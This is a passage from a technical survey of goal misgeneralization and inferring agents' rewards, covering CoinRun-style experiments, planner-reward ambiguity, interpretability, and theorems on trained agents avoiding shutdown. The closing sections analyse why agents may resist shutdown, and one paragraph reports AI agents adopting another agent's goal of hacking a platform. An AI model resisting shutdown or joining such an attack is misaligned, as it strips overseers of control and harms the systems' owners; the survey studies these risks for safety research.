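### When a few training levels tell the goals apart

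Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin elsewhere in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that higher proportions helped more. Later work suggests that CoinRun was a fairly easy case. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of "distinguishing" levels in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier games. A level is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy goal can fall short on the true one.

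Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. This happened in a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner and in a version of keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Any proportion of levels with the cheese elsewhere, however small, would let an observer with unlimited data rule out the corner as the goal, because those levels would no longer belong to the mask and the observer could use their rewards. A learner can still pursue the corner, because failing in rare levels barely lowers its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that fails completely in those levels and plays perfectly in the rest loses at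 most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible return, it may therefore end with this policy. In a deployment consisting entirely of distinguishing levels, the same policy could lose most of the available reward.

The theorem shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias.

They propose training for minimax regret instead. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. An adversary selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of them.

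In theory this works for any mix of levels. An agent that can see which level it is in could play every level optimally, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in every mix of levels, including any it meets after training.

In practice it helped in most cases. In the maze with the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, which could also make small edits to existing levels and had access to each level's true maximum return, succeeded in all three games at every positive proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

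Designers usually don't know the true maximum return, though. When the method had to estimate it from the agent's best results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done there.

If no training level was distinguishing, the adversary had nothing to select, and the level-editing method worked only when its edits could create distinguishing levels. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. It therefore usefully shrinks the mask but gives no guidance about levels that remain inside it.

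### Colour, shape and the random seed

The experiment with the yellow gem seemed to show that agents favour colour over shape when the training reward does not distinguish between them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training over 1,000 agents and evaluating them on more than 10 million episodes.

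Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found some problems with the original set-up. The game shrinks its images before passing them to the network, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so these flaws do not account for the result.

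Next they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and were just as good at getting through mazes. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went for the line and others went for the gem.

The explanation seems to lie in how the network receives colour. Each image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, with the same training reward. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both a green line and a yellow gem, and its choice may then depend on shape, but one that relies on the red channel can't detect the green line and goes for the gem.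 An apparent preference for shape in one agent and for colour in another may come from an arbitrary choice between two channels.

To test this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem.

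Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If a trait occurs in one in 512 agents, a researcher who trained ten would have about a 2% chance of seeing it.

In more recent experiments, agents tended to follow the shape of their training goal more than its colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. An agent's choices were fairly consistent. When they fitted one score for each object to some of the pairs, they could use the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, because each stage had only one goal object. Brown and Young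 attribute the preference for shape to their use of a convolutional network.

Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, so the type of network alone cannot explain the different results. The two studies also differed in image size, objects and network details, any of which might matter. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and given the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, it would be risky to draw strong conclusions from any single agent's preferences.

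### Why the selection is not an observer's prior

An observer's prior over rewards affects what the observer concludes, whereas training affects which goal the agent actually pursues. In the corridor, changing the penalty on large rewards changed the observer's conclusion about the middle cell but not the robot's behaviour. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the seed, the agent walked to a different object. Its choice depends on the network, the optimiser and the random numbers used in training.

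An observer who updates a prior by Bayes' rule also reaches the same conclusion whatever the order of the evidence, but the order of training can affect what an agent learns. Brown and Young trained some of their agents to reach one object and then another. After the second stage, these agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them.

Brown and Young model this by giving each colour and shape a weight and adding the two to get the value of an object. Training on a goal raises the weights of its features until the goal's value reaches a target. In the simplest version of the model, all features are equally easy to learn and all weights start at zero. If the target is 4, training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its value is already 2 because of the colour, so training adds only 2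 more, divided equally between red and ring. The final weights are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring.

Given a choice between a black cross and a black ring, this agent would reach the cross first in 73% of the episodes in which it reached either, even though it was trained on rings more recently. If the two stages were reversed, it would favour the ring just as strongly. The full model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well overall, so the effect of order is real but fairly small in these experiments.

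There is some theoretical support for treating the learner's bias as a kind of prior after all. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that holds a probability distribution over all the settings of a network's parameters. After $n$ trajectories, it weights each setting by $e^{-nG}$, where $G$ is the estimated regret. The total weight near a given policy is then larger the smaller the value of

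$nG + \lambda\log n$,

leaving out smaller terms. The number $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the policy is for that network. The learner favours simple policies at first and moves to a more complex one once the saving in regret is worth it.

This fits the experiments with rare levels quite well. Suppose ignoring the cheese adds 0.5 to the regret in each distinguishing level, and the policy of going for the cheese has a coefficient 10 higher, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 2% of levels are distinguishing, the two policies' regrets differ by 0.01, and the learner switches to the cheese after about 9,100 trajectories. If 0.1% are distinguishing, it switches after about 250,000. If none are, both policies have the same regret and the learner keeps the simpler one forever.

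Elliott and colleagues also trained a real network in a small grid, with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went directly to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply and estimated complexity rose at each change.

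So a learner may well have something like a prior in favour of simplicity, but it differs from an observer's prior because it is a distribution over the parameters of a particular network, not over rewards. A goal that is simple for one network may be complex for another, as the colour channels suggest. The idealised learner also keeps a distribution over parameters, while a training run ends with a single set. If the idealised learner pooled the data from two stages of training, the order of the stages would not matter, so the order effects found by Brown and Young suggest that real training departs from the ideal here too.

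### One network, two proxies

Even after training has produced a single agent, it may be unclear which objective to ascribe to it. The CoinRun agent's objective could have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

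The agent had an actor and a critic. The critic's estimates of future reward were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training, and they fell once the agent passed through. If the actor had been trying to reach the states with the highest estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference anywhere.

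Treating a critic's values as evidence of a goal requires some care, for the reasons discussed under potential shaping. An accurate critic would have learned in training to assign a high value near the end of a level, because the agent was about to receive its reward. Comparing the critic's values with and without a coin gives better evidence. With no coin at the end there is no reward to come, so a critic that had learned to track the coin would have lowered its estimate.

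The actor and the critic shared most of their image-processing layers and learned from the same rewards, yet they generalized differently. This difference didn't reduce reward during training, because moving right and approaching the wall were the same thing. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic's output, so the difference isn't corrected. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic learned the true value function.

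An observer who watched only the agent's movements would infer a reward for going right. If the observer instead treated the critic's estimates as the agent's objective, they would infer a reward for being at the wall and would have predicted the wrong behaviour in all 114 cases. Each description fits one part of the network, and no single objective may fit both parts.

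## Agents that may not be optimising any reward

When the keys-and-chests agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use, it may have been planning well for a reward that valued keys. Or it may have been planning badly for a reward that valued only opened chests, by overestimating how many keys it would need. Its behaviour fits both explanations. If its planning improved, it would collect the spare keys more efficiently under the first explanation and stop collecting them under the second.

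An observer needs a behavioural model to choose between the two. The theorems so far take this model as given. If the observer must also infer it, the ambiguity becomes much larger.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the behavioural model as unknown, along with the reward. This model, which they call a planner, is a function $p$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. It includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's full policy $\pi$ learns only that $p(R) = \pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, because a planner that always returns $\pi$ satisfies this equation whatever the reward $R$ is.

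Three simple pairs always fit. The first combines this indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward $R_\pi$ that is 1 for the action $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other. The third combines a planner that minimises immediate reward with the reward $-R_\pi$. Likewise, for any pair that fits, reversing the sign of the reward and using a planner that reverses it back leaves the policy unchanged.

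For the robot that always steps right along its corridor, this gives at least five explanations.

| Planner | Reward | How to help the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-run reward | 1 for being in the right-hand cell | Get it to that cell |
| Minimises long-run reward | −1 for being in the right-hand cell | Keep it out of that cell |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for stepping right | Let it keep stepping right |
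| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for stepping right | Stop it from stepping right |
| Indifferent | 0 | Nothing helps or harms it |

Watching the robot in more corridors may not help. Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability shrinks as the observer sees more environments, but here pairs of all five kinds would still fit even if the observer knew what the agent would do in every state of every environment.

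An assistant who wants to serve the robot cannot hedge very well either. If the robot starts in the middle, its return ranges from 0 to 10 under the first reward in the table and from −10 to 0 under the second. A policy halfway between the extremes falls 5 short of the best return under both rewards, and any other policy does worse under one of them. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that any policy the assistant follows has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible.

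Observers can make progress if they restrict the planners they consider. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the same work, discusses a study in which simulated agents chose between vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops. Some agents planned consistently, while others gave in to temptation when they passed a doughnut shop. The researchers inferred both preferences and planning style with decent results, but they considered only six planners, none of which worked against its own reward. Even then, some of their conclusions took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee its own temptations".

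### Why simplicity does not settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a preference for simple explanations does not justify dismissing the odder rows of the table as contrived, as most people would. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an object.

If a pair fits the policy, applying its planner to its reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, to compute $R_\pi$, we run the policy's program and return 1 if its output matches the action in question. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest pairs that fit.

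Suppose these extra lines never add more than 100 bits, and the pair we would consider reasonable is 1,000 bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. A prior that halves the probability with each additional bit then favours each degenerate pair over the reasonable one by a factor of at least $2^{900}$. The prior also barely distinguishes the reasonable pair from its negation, because reversing two signs takes very little code.

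The weakest step is the claim that the reasonable pair is much longer, which Mindermann and Armstrong state only as a conjecture. They argue that for a human, the pair would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so a particular division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes contains information that the behaviour does not.

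The conjecture may well be false for an artificial planner with a simple reward. The shortest description of its policy might be "plan optimally for this reward", in which case the degenerate pairs would need extra code. Twenty extra bits would favour the intended pair by about a million to one. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and the negated pair would remain about as simple as the intended one.

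People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. The earlier version gives the example of a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, swears and turns red. We infer from this that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly, but a planner-reward pair that treats the blush as one more action fits the behaviour just as well.

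### Small errors in the behavioural model

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in an observer's behavioural model are tolerable. Let $f$ be the observer's model and $g$ the process that actually turns the agent's reward $R^*$ into behaviour. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The model is robust to the difference between $f$ and $g$ if $R_H$ always ranks policies in the same order as $R^*$.

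Skalse and Abate prove that a model which gives the right order when it is correct is robust to $g$ if and only if

$g(R) = f(t(R))$ for every reward $R$,

where $t$ is some transformation, other than one that leaves $f$ unchanged, that preserves the order of policies. They also prove that two rewards order all policies in the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

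Together, these results show that an observer using the soft-optimal model can safely be wrong only about the agent's temperature. Shaping and S'-redistribution do not affect a soft-optimal policy, so only the multiplication matters, and multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the temperature by $c$. Any other error leads to a wrong ordering for at least some rewards, provided that the model can explain the behaviour at all.

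In the example of the weakly connected button from the section on several environments, even a slight habit can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. A soft-optimal agent rewarded for being in state B presses the button on 49.8% of its visits to A, while one rewarded for being in A presses it on 50.2%. Suppose an agent rewarded for B also has a slight habit of pressing buttons, which raises its rate by 0.4 percentage points, to 50.2%. An observer choosing between the two rewards will pick A, and will become more confident with more data. In the environment where the agent can choose its next state freely, the observer would then expect it to choose B 29% of the time, but it would actually do so 71% of the time.

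### Beliefs as a third unknown

An agent's choices also depend on what it believes about the world. In the chain, going left earns 1, while going right leads to $s_1$, where the last step earns 2. Suppose an agent usually goes left. It may have this reward but believe that going right reaches $s_1$ only half the time and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. Or it may know the true dynamics but value the last step at only 1.

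With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9 in the first case and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the second. Even the frequencies of the agent's actions would therefore be the same. If the agent then learned that going right always reaches $s_1$, it would switch to going right in the first case but not in the second. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) states the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover an agent's goal and world model together from behaviour alone.

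#### When the observer knows the goal but not the model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an agent's past behaviour implies about its choices after its environment changes. They assume that the agent maximises a utility whose values the observer can see, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in training. Even these assumptions do not determine what the agent believes about new conditions.

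In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and two of the five types have blood pressure 1. Treatment 1 works for both of those types, while treatment 0 works for only one of them. Across all patients, treatment 1 works for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%.

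Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. The drug changes nothing for the 40% who were already at that level, so the observer knows what the AI believes about them. For the other 60%, the training data contain nothing about how the treatments work at level 1. The AI may believe that treatment 1 will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The difference between treatment 1's success rate and treatment 0's could then be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

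The bounds are tighter when the new condition was common in training. If 90% of patients had been at level 1, and successes at level 1 amounted to 60% of all patients under treatment 1 and 30% under treatment 0, then treatment 0 could work for at most 40% of patients under the new condition, so the observer could rule it out. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no choice if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what.

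They also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended utility. If the proxy counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good, whatever the treatment and blood pressure, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage in the original example falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If it counted every good outcome as good, the bound would still be −0.6, because it might count some bad outcomes as good too. With no assumption linking the proxy to the intended utility, the bound falls to −1, its lowest possible value. So the method can allow for some uncertainty about the goal, but only if the observer supplies a limit on it.

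#### Recovering the model from a known goal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show that an observer who can set an agent's goals can recover its knowledge of the environment from its choices. The observer offers the agent a series of bets. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) describes one version, in which the agent must try a certain action in a certain state $n$ times. Its first move commits it to betting that the action will lead to a particular next state either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times.

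If $n$ is 100 and the agent switches from the second bet to the first at around $k = 30$, it is acting as if the transition has a probability of about 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that, for an agent that can pursue up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence and succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in each estimated probability $P$ is at most

$\sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$.

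For $P = 0.3$ and $n = 101$, this is 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the dynamics with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The method cannot work for an agent whose goals concern only the next state, because acting optimally then requires no knowledge of the probabilities.

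Nayebi extends the result to agents that choose at random and do well only on average. But if the agent sees only part of the state, environments with different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour on every goal of limited length.

IRL infers the goal from the policy and the world model, while Richens and colleagues infer the world model from the policy and the goal. An observer who knows only the policy can therefore use neither method. Suppose a maze agent told to fetch the cheese always goes to the top right corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere. An observer who assumes the agent is following the instruction will conclude that it believes the cheese is in the corner, while one who assumes it can see where the cheese is will conclude that it wants to reach the corner.

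### What access to the network adds

The designers of a trained network know much more about it than an observer can learn by watching an animal or a person. They know its training reward and training data, so they know how well it performed and which situations it encountered. They may therefore have reason to assume, as Bellot and colleagues do, that its beliefs about the training environment are accurate. The training reward is also an obvious candidate for the network's objective, although CoinRun shows that it can be the wrong one.

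Researchers can also give the network any input, including situations that could never arise in training. This removes the mask, since they can put the coin anywhere and see what the agent does. They can copy the network to repeat a test as often as they want, and a policy network often outputs its action probabilities directly. The observer of the weak button needed about 50,000 visits to A to distinguish two rewards, but someone with the network could read off the difference at once.

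Running unlimited copies of an agent on varied inputs can, in principle, reveal its complete policy. But Mindermann and Armstrong's argument already assumes the complete policy is known, so such tests cannot resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward. Examining the agent's weights could, because two networks with the same policy may compute it in different ways.

Behaviour shows what a planner does with one reward. The pairs in the table all predict the same behaviour for the current reward, but they differ in what the planner would do with other rewards. If we could replace the robot's reward with one for the left-hand cell, the indifferent planner would keep stepping right, while a planner that maximises long-run reward would turn around. So if researchers could find where a network stores its goal and write in a new one, the resulting behaviour would help to show what kind of planner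 it has. Even this test could not rule out the negated pair, because reversing both signs also reverses the new reward. The negated pair and the original therefore predict the same behaviour and, for that purpose, differ only in how they describe the network.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. They found eleven channels in its network that tracked the location of the cheese, and could partly control where the agent went by changing the activity in these channels. They concluded that the network had several goals that depended on context, with redundant representations spread across it.

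This is evidence that the network uses the cheese's location, so a purely indifferent planner describes it poorly. It is less clear whether the researchers changed a goal or a belief. Activity that tracks the cheese could represent "the cheese is here" or "go here", and changing it would redirect the mouse in either case.

More recent work has the same difficulty with interpretation. Researchers often train a probe, a simple model that reads some quantity from a network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or both. Levine adds that a probe can pick up something that only correlates with the feature of interest. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

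Researchers have had more success working out the complete algorithms that networks learn for small mathematical tasks. Levine describes networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime using a discrete Fourier transform. Related networks that multiply elements of more complicated groups use different components of the mathematical structure depending on the random seed. In these cases, researchers know what a correct answer looks like and have a mathematical theory of the possible solutions, but they have no comparable theory of how a network might represent a goal.

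### Is there an objective to find?

Some of the disagreement is about whether it makes sense to ask which reward a trained network is optimising. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly value reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent can acquire many habits and preferences this way without representing reward, let alone seeking it.

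Levine cites the essay and agrees that agents often do not adopt the training reward as their objective, particularly when the environment changes after training. For example, the sphere-following agent described earlier kept following the wrong bot while losing points. Agents can also acquire goals outside training. Levine mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site.

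Turner's argument allows for exceptions. Some systems do pursue reward, in that they learn to predict it and search for actions that maximise the prediction. An agent could also learn to seek reward because seeking it worked well in training. An agent that does not value reward may still have some other objective.

Rohin Shah's *Definitions of "objective" should be Probable and Predictive* (2023) proposes two requirements for any definition of "objective" used in arguments about AI risk. There should be good reason to expect that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense, and knowing that a system has one should help to predict its behaviour in new situations.

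The definitions used so far have trouble meeting both requirements. A behavioural objective easily meets the first, because every system has one, even a bottle cap. It has trouble with the second because many rewards fit the same training behaviour but imply different behaviour in new situations. A mesa-objective would be more predictive, because a system that searches for plans that score well on it will probably do so in new situations too. But it is less clear that trained networks contain such a search, and neither the CoinRun experiments nor the study of the maze network established that they do.

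MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it is soft-optimal for some reward than by guessing at random. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and takes the one with the higher reward 75% of the time. With the best choice of temperature, assuming soft-optimality for that reward improves the prediction by about 0.19 bits per choice. An agent that always takes the better action scores the maximum of 1 bit, and an agent that tosses a coin scores 0.

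The score depends on which rewards we allow. If we allow any reward, $R_\pi$ perfectly predicts every agent that always does the same thing in the same state, so a simple device with fixed responses gets the maximum score. Restricting the rewards avoids this, but someone has to choose the restriction. The measure also cannot distinguish rewards related by potential shaping, so an agent can score highly for one reward in training and still behave quite differently after the discount factor or the dynamics change.

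We can also test whether the system keeps reaching the supposed goal when we change what its actions do. Levine gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat increases the output, which makes the room colder still. By this standard, the thermostat pursues a temperature only while the equipment around it stays the same. We would have much stronger reason to attribute the goal to an agent that kept the room warm after such changes, and knowing the goal would help us predict what the agent did next.

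Levine also describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to many such changes. If an agent stays close to optimal for a known utility under every local change to its environment, someone who can query its policy can recover an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to that utility. Because the utility must already be known, the theorem can't be used to identify the agent's goal, but it does distinguish agents that adapt from those that repeat what worked in training.

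Trained agents may pass some of these tests and fail others. "Move right" predicts what the CoinRun agent did both when the researchers moved the coin and when they let the agent walk through the wall. But neither change affected the direction each button moves the character, so we don't know whether the agent would still go right if the left and right buttons were swapped.

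## Shutdown and honest answers: theorems about goals that training leaves open

We can ask what would follow if a trained agent had an objective that fitted its training, even if we don't know whether it has one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that rewarding a system for correct answers may produce a system that predicts what its evaluators will believe. Both results depend on how training selects one goal from the many that fit it.

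### The shutdown setting

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of a finite environment into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. A goal assigns a reward to each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited. In CoinRun, for example, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

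The agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down. Shutdown is a terminal state, and the agent collects that state's reward only once. The other actions lead to other unvisited states, and the agent cannot return to any training state. No reward is negative.

A state is recurrent if some policy is certain to return to it. The agent can collect the reward of such a state repeatedly, so the total discounted reward from it depends on the expected discounted number of visits, $V$, where a visit on the first step counts as 1. If the agent can enter a room in one step and stay there forever, $V = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the room is 30 steps away, $V$ is 0.47 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 75 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Krakovna and Kramar prove that $V$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

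### Swapping two rewards

Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal, and take a recurrent state with $V$ above 1. Shutdown earns $r_{\text{term}}$ once. Going to the recurrent state and returning to it earns at least $V r_{\text{rec}}$, since no reward along the way is negative. Because shutdown is optimal, $r_{\text{term}} \ge V r_{\text{rec}}$, so $r_{\text{term}}$ must be larger than $r_{\text{rec}}$ unless both are zero.

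Swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state worth at least $V r_{\text{term}}$ and shutdown worth only $r_{\text{rec}}$, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

The table shows the swaps for an agent that can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Goal | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Shut down (20, against 10 in room A) |
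| Swapped with A | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | Stay in room A (200) |
| Swapped with B | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 0 | Stay in room B (200) |
| Swapped with C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | Stay in room C (200) |

Every goal that accepts shutdown has three counterparts like these that avoid it. No two goals share a counterpart, because the room with the largest reward is the one that was swapped, so we can reverse the swap to recover the original goal. So at least three goals avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it. If training picks a goal uniformly at random, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least 3/4. With $n$ suitable recurrent states, the bound is $n/(n+1)$.

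This argument is an instance of Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem about retargetable decision rules, whose choices we can change by rearranging the rewards among the states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same idea to video games, where agents that are more retargetable make more similar decisions, such as leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge.

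The bound can be very loose. If the four rewards in the example are independent and uniform between 0 and the same maximum, shutdown is optimal only when its reward is more than ten times that of every room, which has a probability of 1 in 4,000.

### A missing condition

The proof also requires each swapped goal to remain training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar say it does, because rearranging the rewards of unvisited states does not change the rewards the agent received in training. But the goal set depends on which actions were optimal in training, which depends partly on the rewards the agent passed up.

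Suppose the agent starts each training episode at a desk. It can finish a task, which ends the episode with a reward of 50, or enter one of the three rooms and stay there. It always finishes the task, so it never sees the rooms. The original goal in the table fits this behaviour, because finishing earns 50 and the best room is worth only 10. After the first swap, room A is worth 200, so an agent with that goal would have entered room A instead of finishing the task. That goal is therefore not training-compatible, and the goals produced by the other two swaps are ruled out for the same reason.

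This example satisfies all the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the new state does not lead to any training state, but the proof also needs a condition on transitions from training states to new states. A sufficient condition is that no untaken action in a training state leads to an unvisited state. CoinRun meets it because the agent cannot move the coin.

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues describes the remaining constraint when an observer sees only the trajectories of an optimal agent that uses all its optimal actions. In the states the agent visits, a reward that fits must meet the same condition as an optimality-preserving transformation, so the agent's actions achieve the best available return and all other actions achieve less. In unvisited states, any actions may be optimal.

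In visited states, the actions the agent doesn't take must still have lower value than the ones it takes, which limits how attractive the states they lead to can be. Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards of unvisited states are therefore not completely free, because the rewards of transitions into those states may have to offset their value. For example, a large penalty for entering room A from the desk could offset a large reward for staying there. Krakovna and Kramar assign rewards only to states and allow no negative rewards, which rules out such a penalty. With a reward of 50 for finishing, the reward of each room can be at most 5.

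The missing condition affects the numbers too. Let the rewards for finishing, shutdown and the three rooms be independent and uniform over the same range, and keep only the goals under which the agent finishes its task. Of these, 40% accept shutdown and 60% avoid it, which is below the supposed minimum of 75%. If there are $k$ training tasks with separate endings, and the agent finishes all of them when it could have entered the same rooms, the share that accepts shutdown is

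$\dfrac{k+1}{k+4}$,

for $k$ of at least 1. With ten tasks, this is 79%. The agent's choices in training are evidence that the rooms are not worth much to it, and this makes shutdown relatively more attractive.

A learner that explores may well have tried the rooms early in training. The rooms would then count as training states, and the assumption that the new state leads to no training states would fail instead. The theorem is safest to apply in situations like CoinRun's, where the agent could not have reached the states in question during training, whatever it did.

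### Does training pick goals at random?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects mainly to the uniform draw. His example is an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk away from it, even if they have never seen an albino snake before. If the draw were uniform, an artificial agent's training would give us no evidence about whether it would steal the snake, because a goal that favours stealing it would be as likely as its counterpart that favours walking away.

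Thorstad argues that current systems instead learn to represent features such as theft, and that these features guide their behaviour in new situations. An agent that had learned to honour requests to stop might do so there too.

This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what a trained network will do. Krakovna and Kramar give every state its own reward, which rules out generalization between similar states. CoinRun also counts against a uniform draw. If each training run set the rewards of unfamiliar states at random, agents trained with different seeds should have pursued many different things in the test levels, but they consistently went to the end.

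Generalization need not favour shutdown, though. An agent trained to finish tasks despite obstacles might treat shutdown as one more obstacle. The swap argument can still be informative if the draw is uneven. Suppose that training favours each goal that accepts shutdown over each of its $n$ counterparts by a factor of at most $c$. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then at most

$\dfrac{c}{c+n}$.

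With three counterparts, this is 25% for a uniform draw but 77% when $c = 10$, and we can infer little from 77% about what the agent will do. With 99 counterparts and the same $c$, it is about 9%. Many recurrent states can therefore offset a moderate bias towards shutdown, but nobody has measured $c$ for a real training process.

The uniform draw also has a technical problem, as Thorstad points out. If rewards can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many goals, and Krakovna and Kramar do not specify what a uniform draw would mean. Thorstad suggests limiting the rewards to a bounded range and rounding them, which would leave a finite set of goals.

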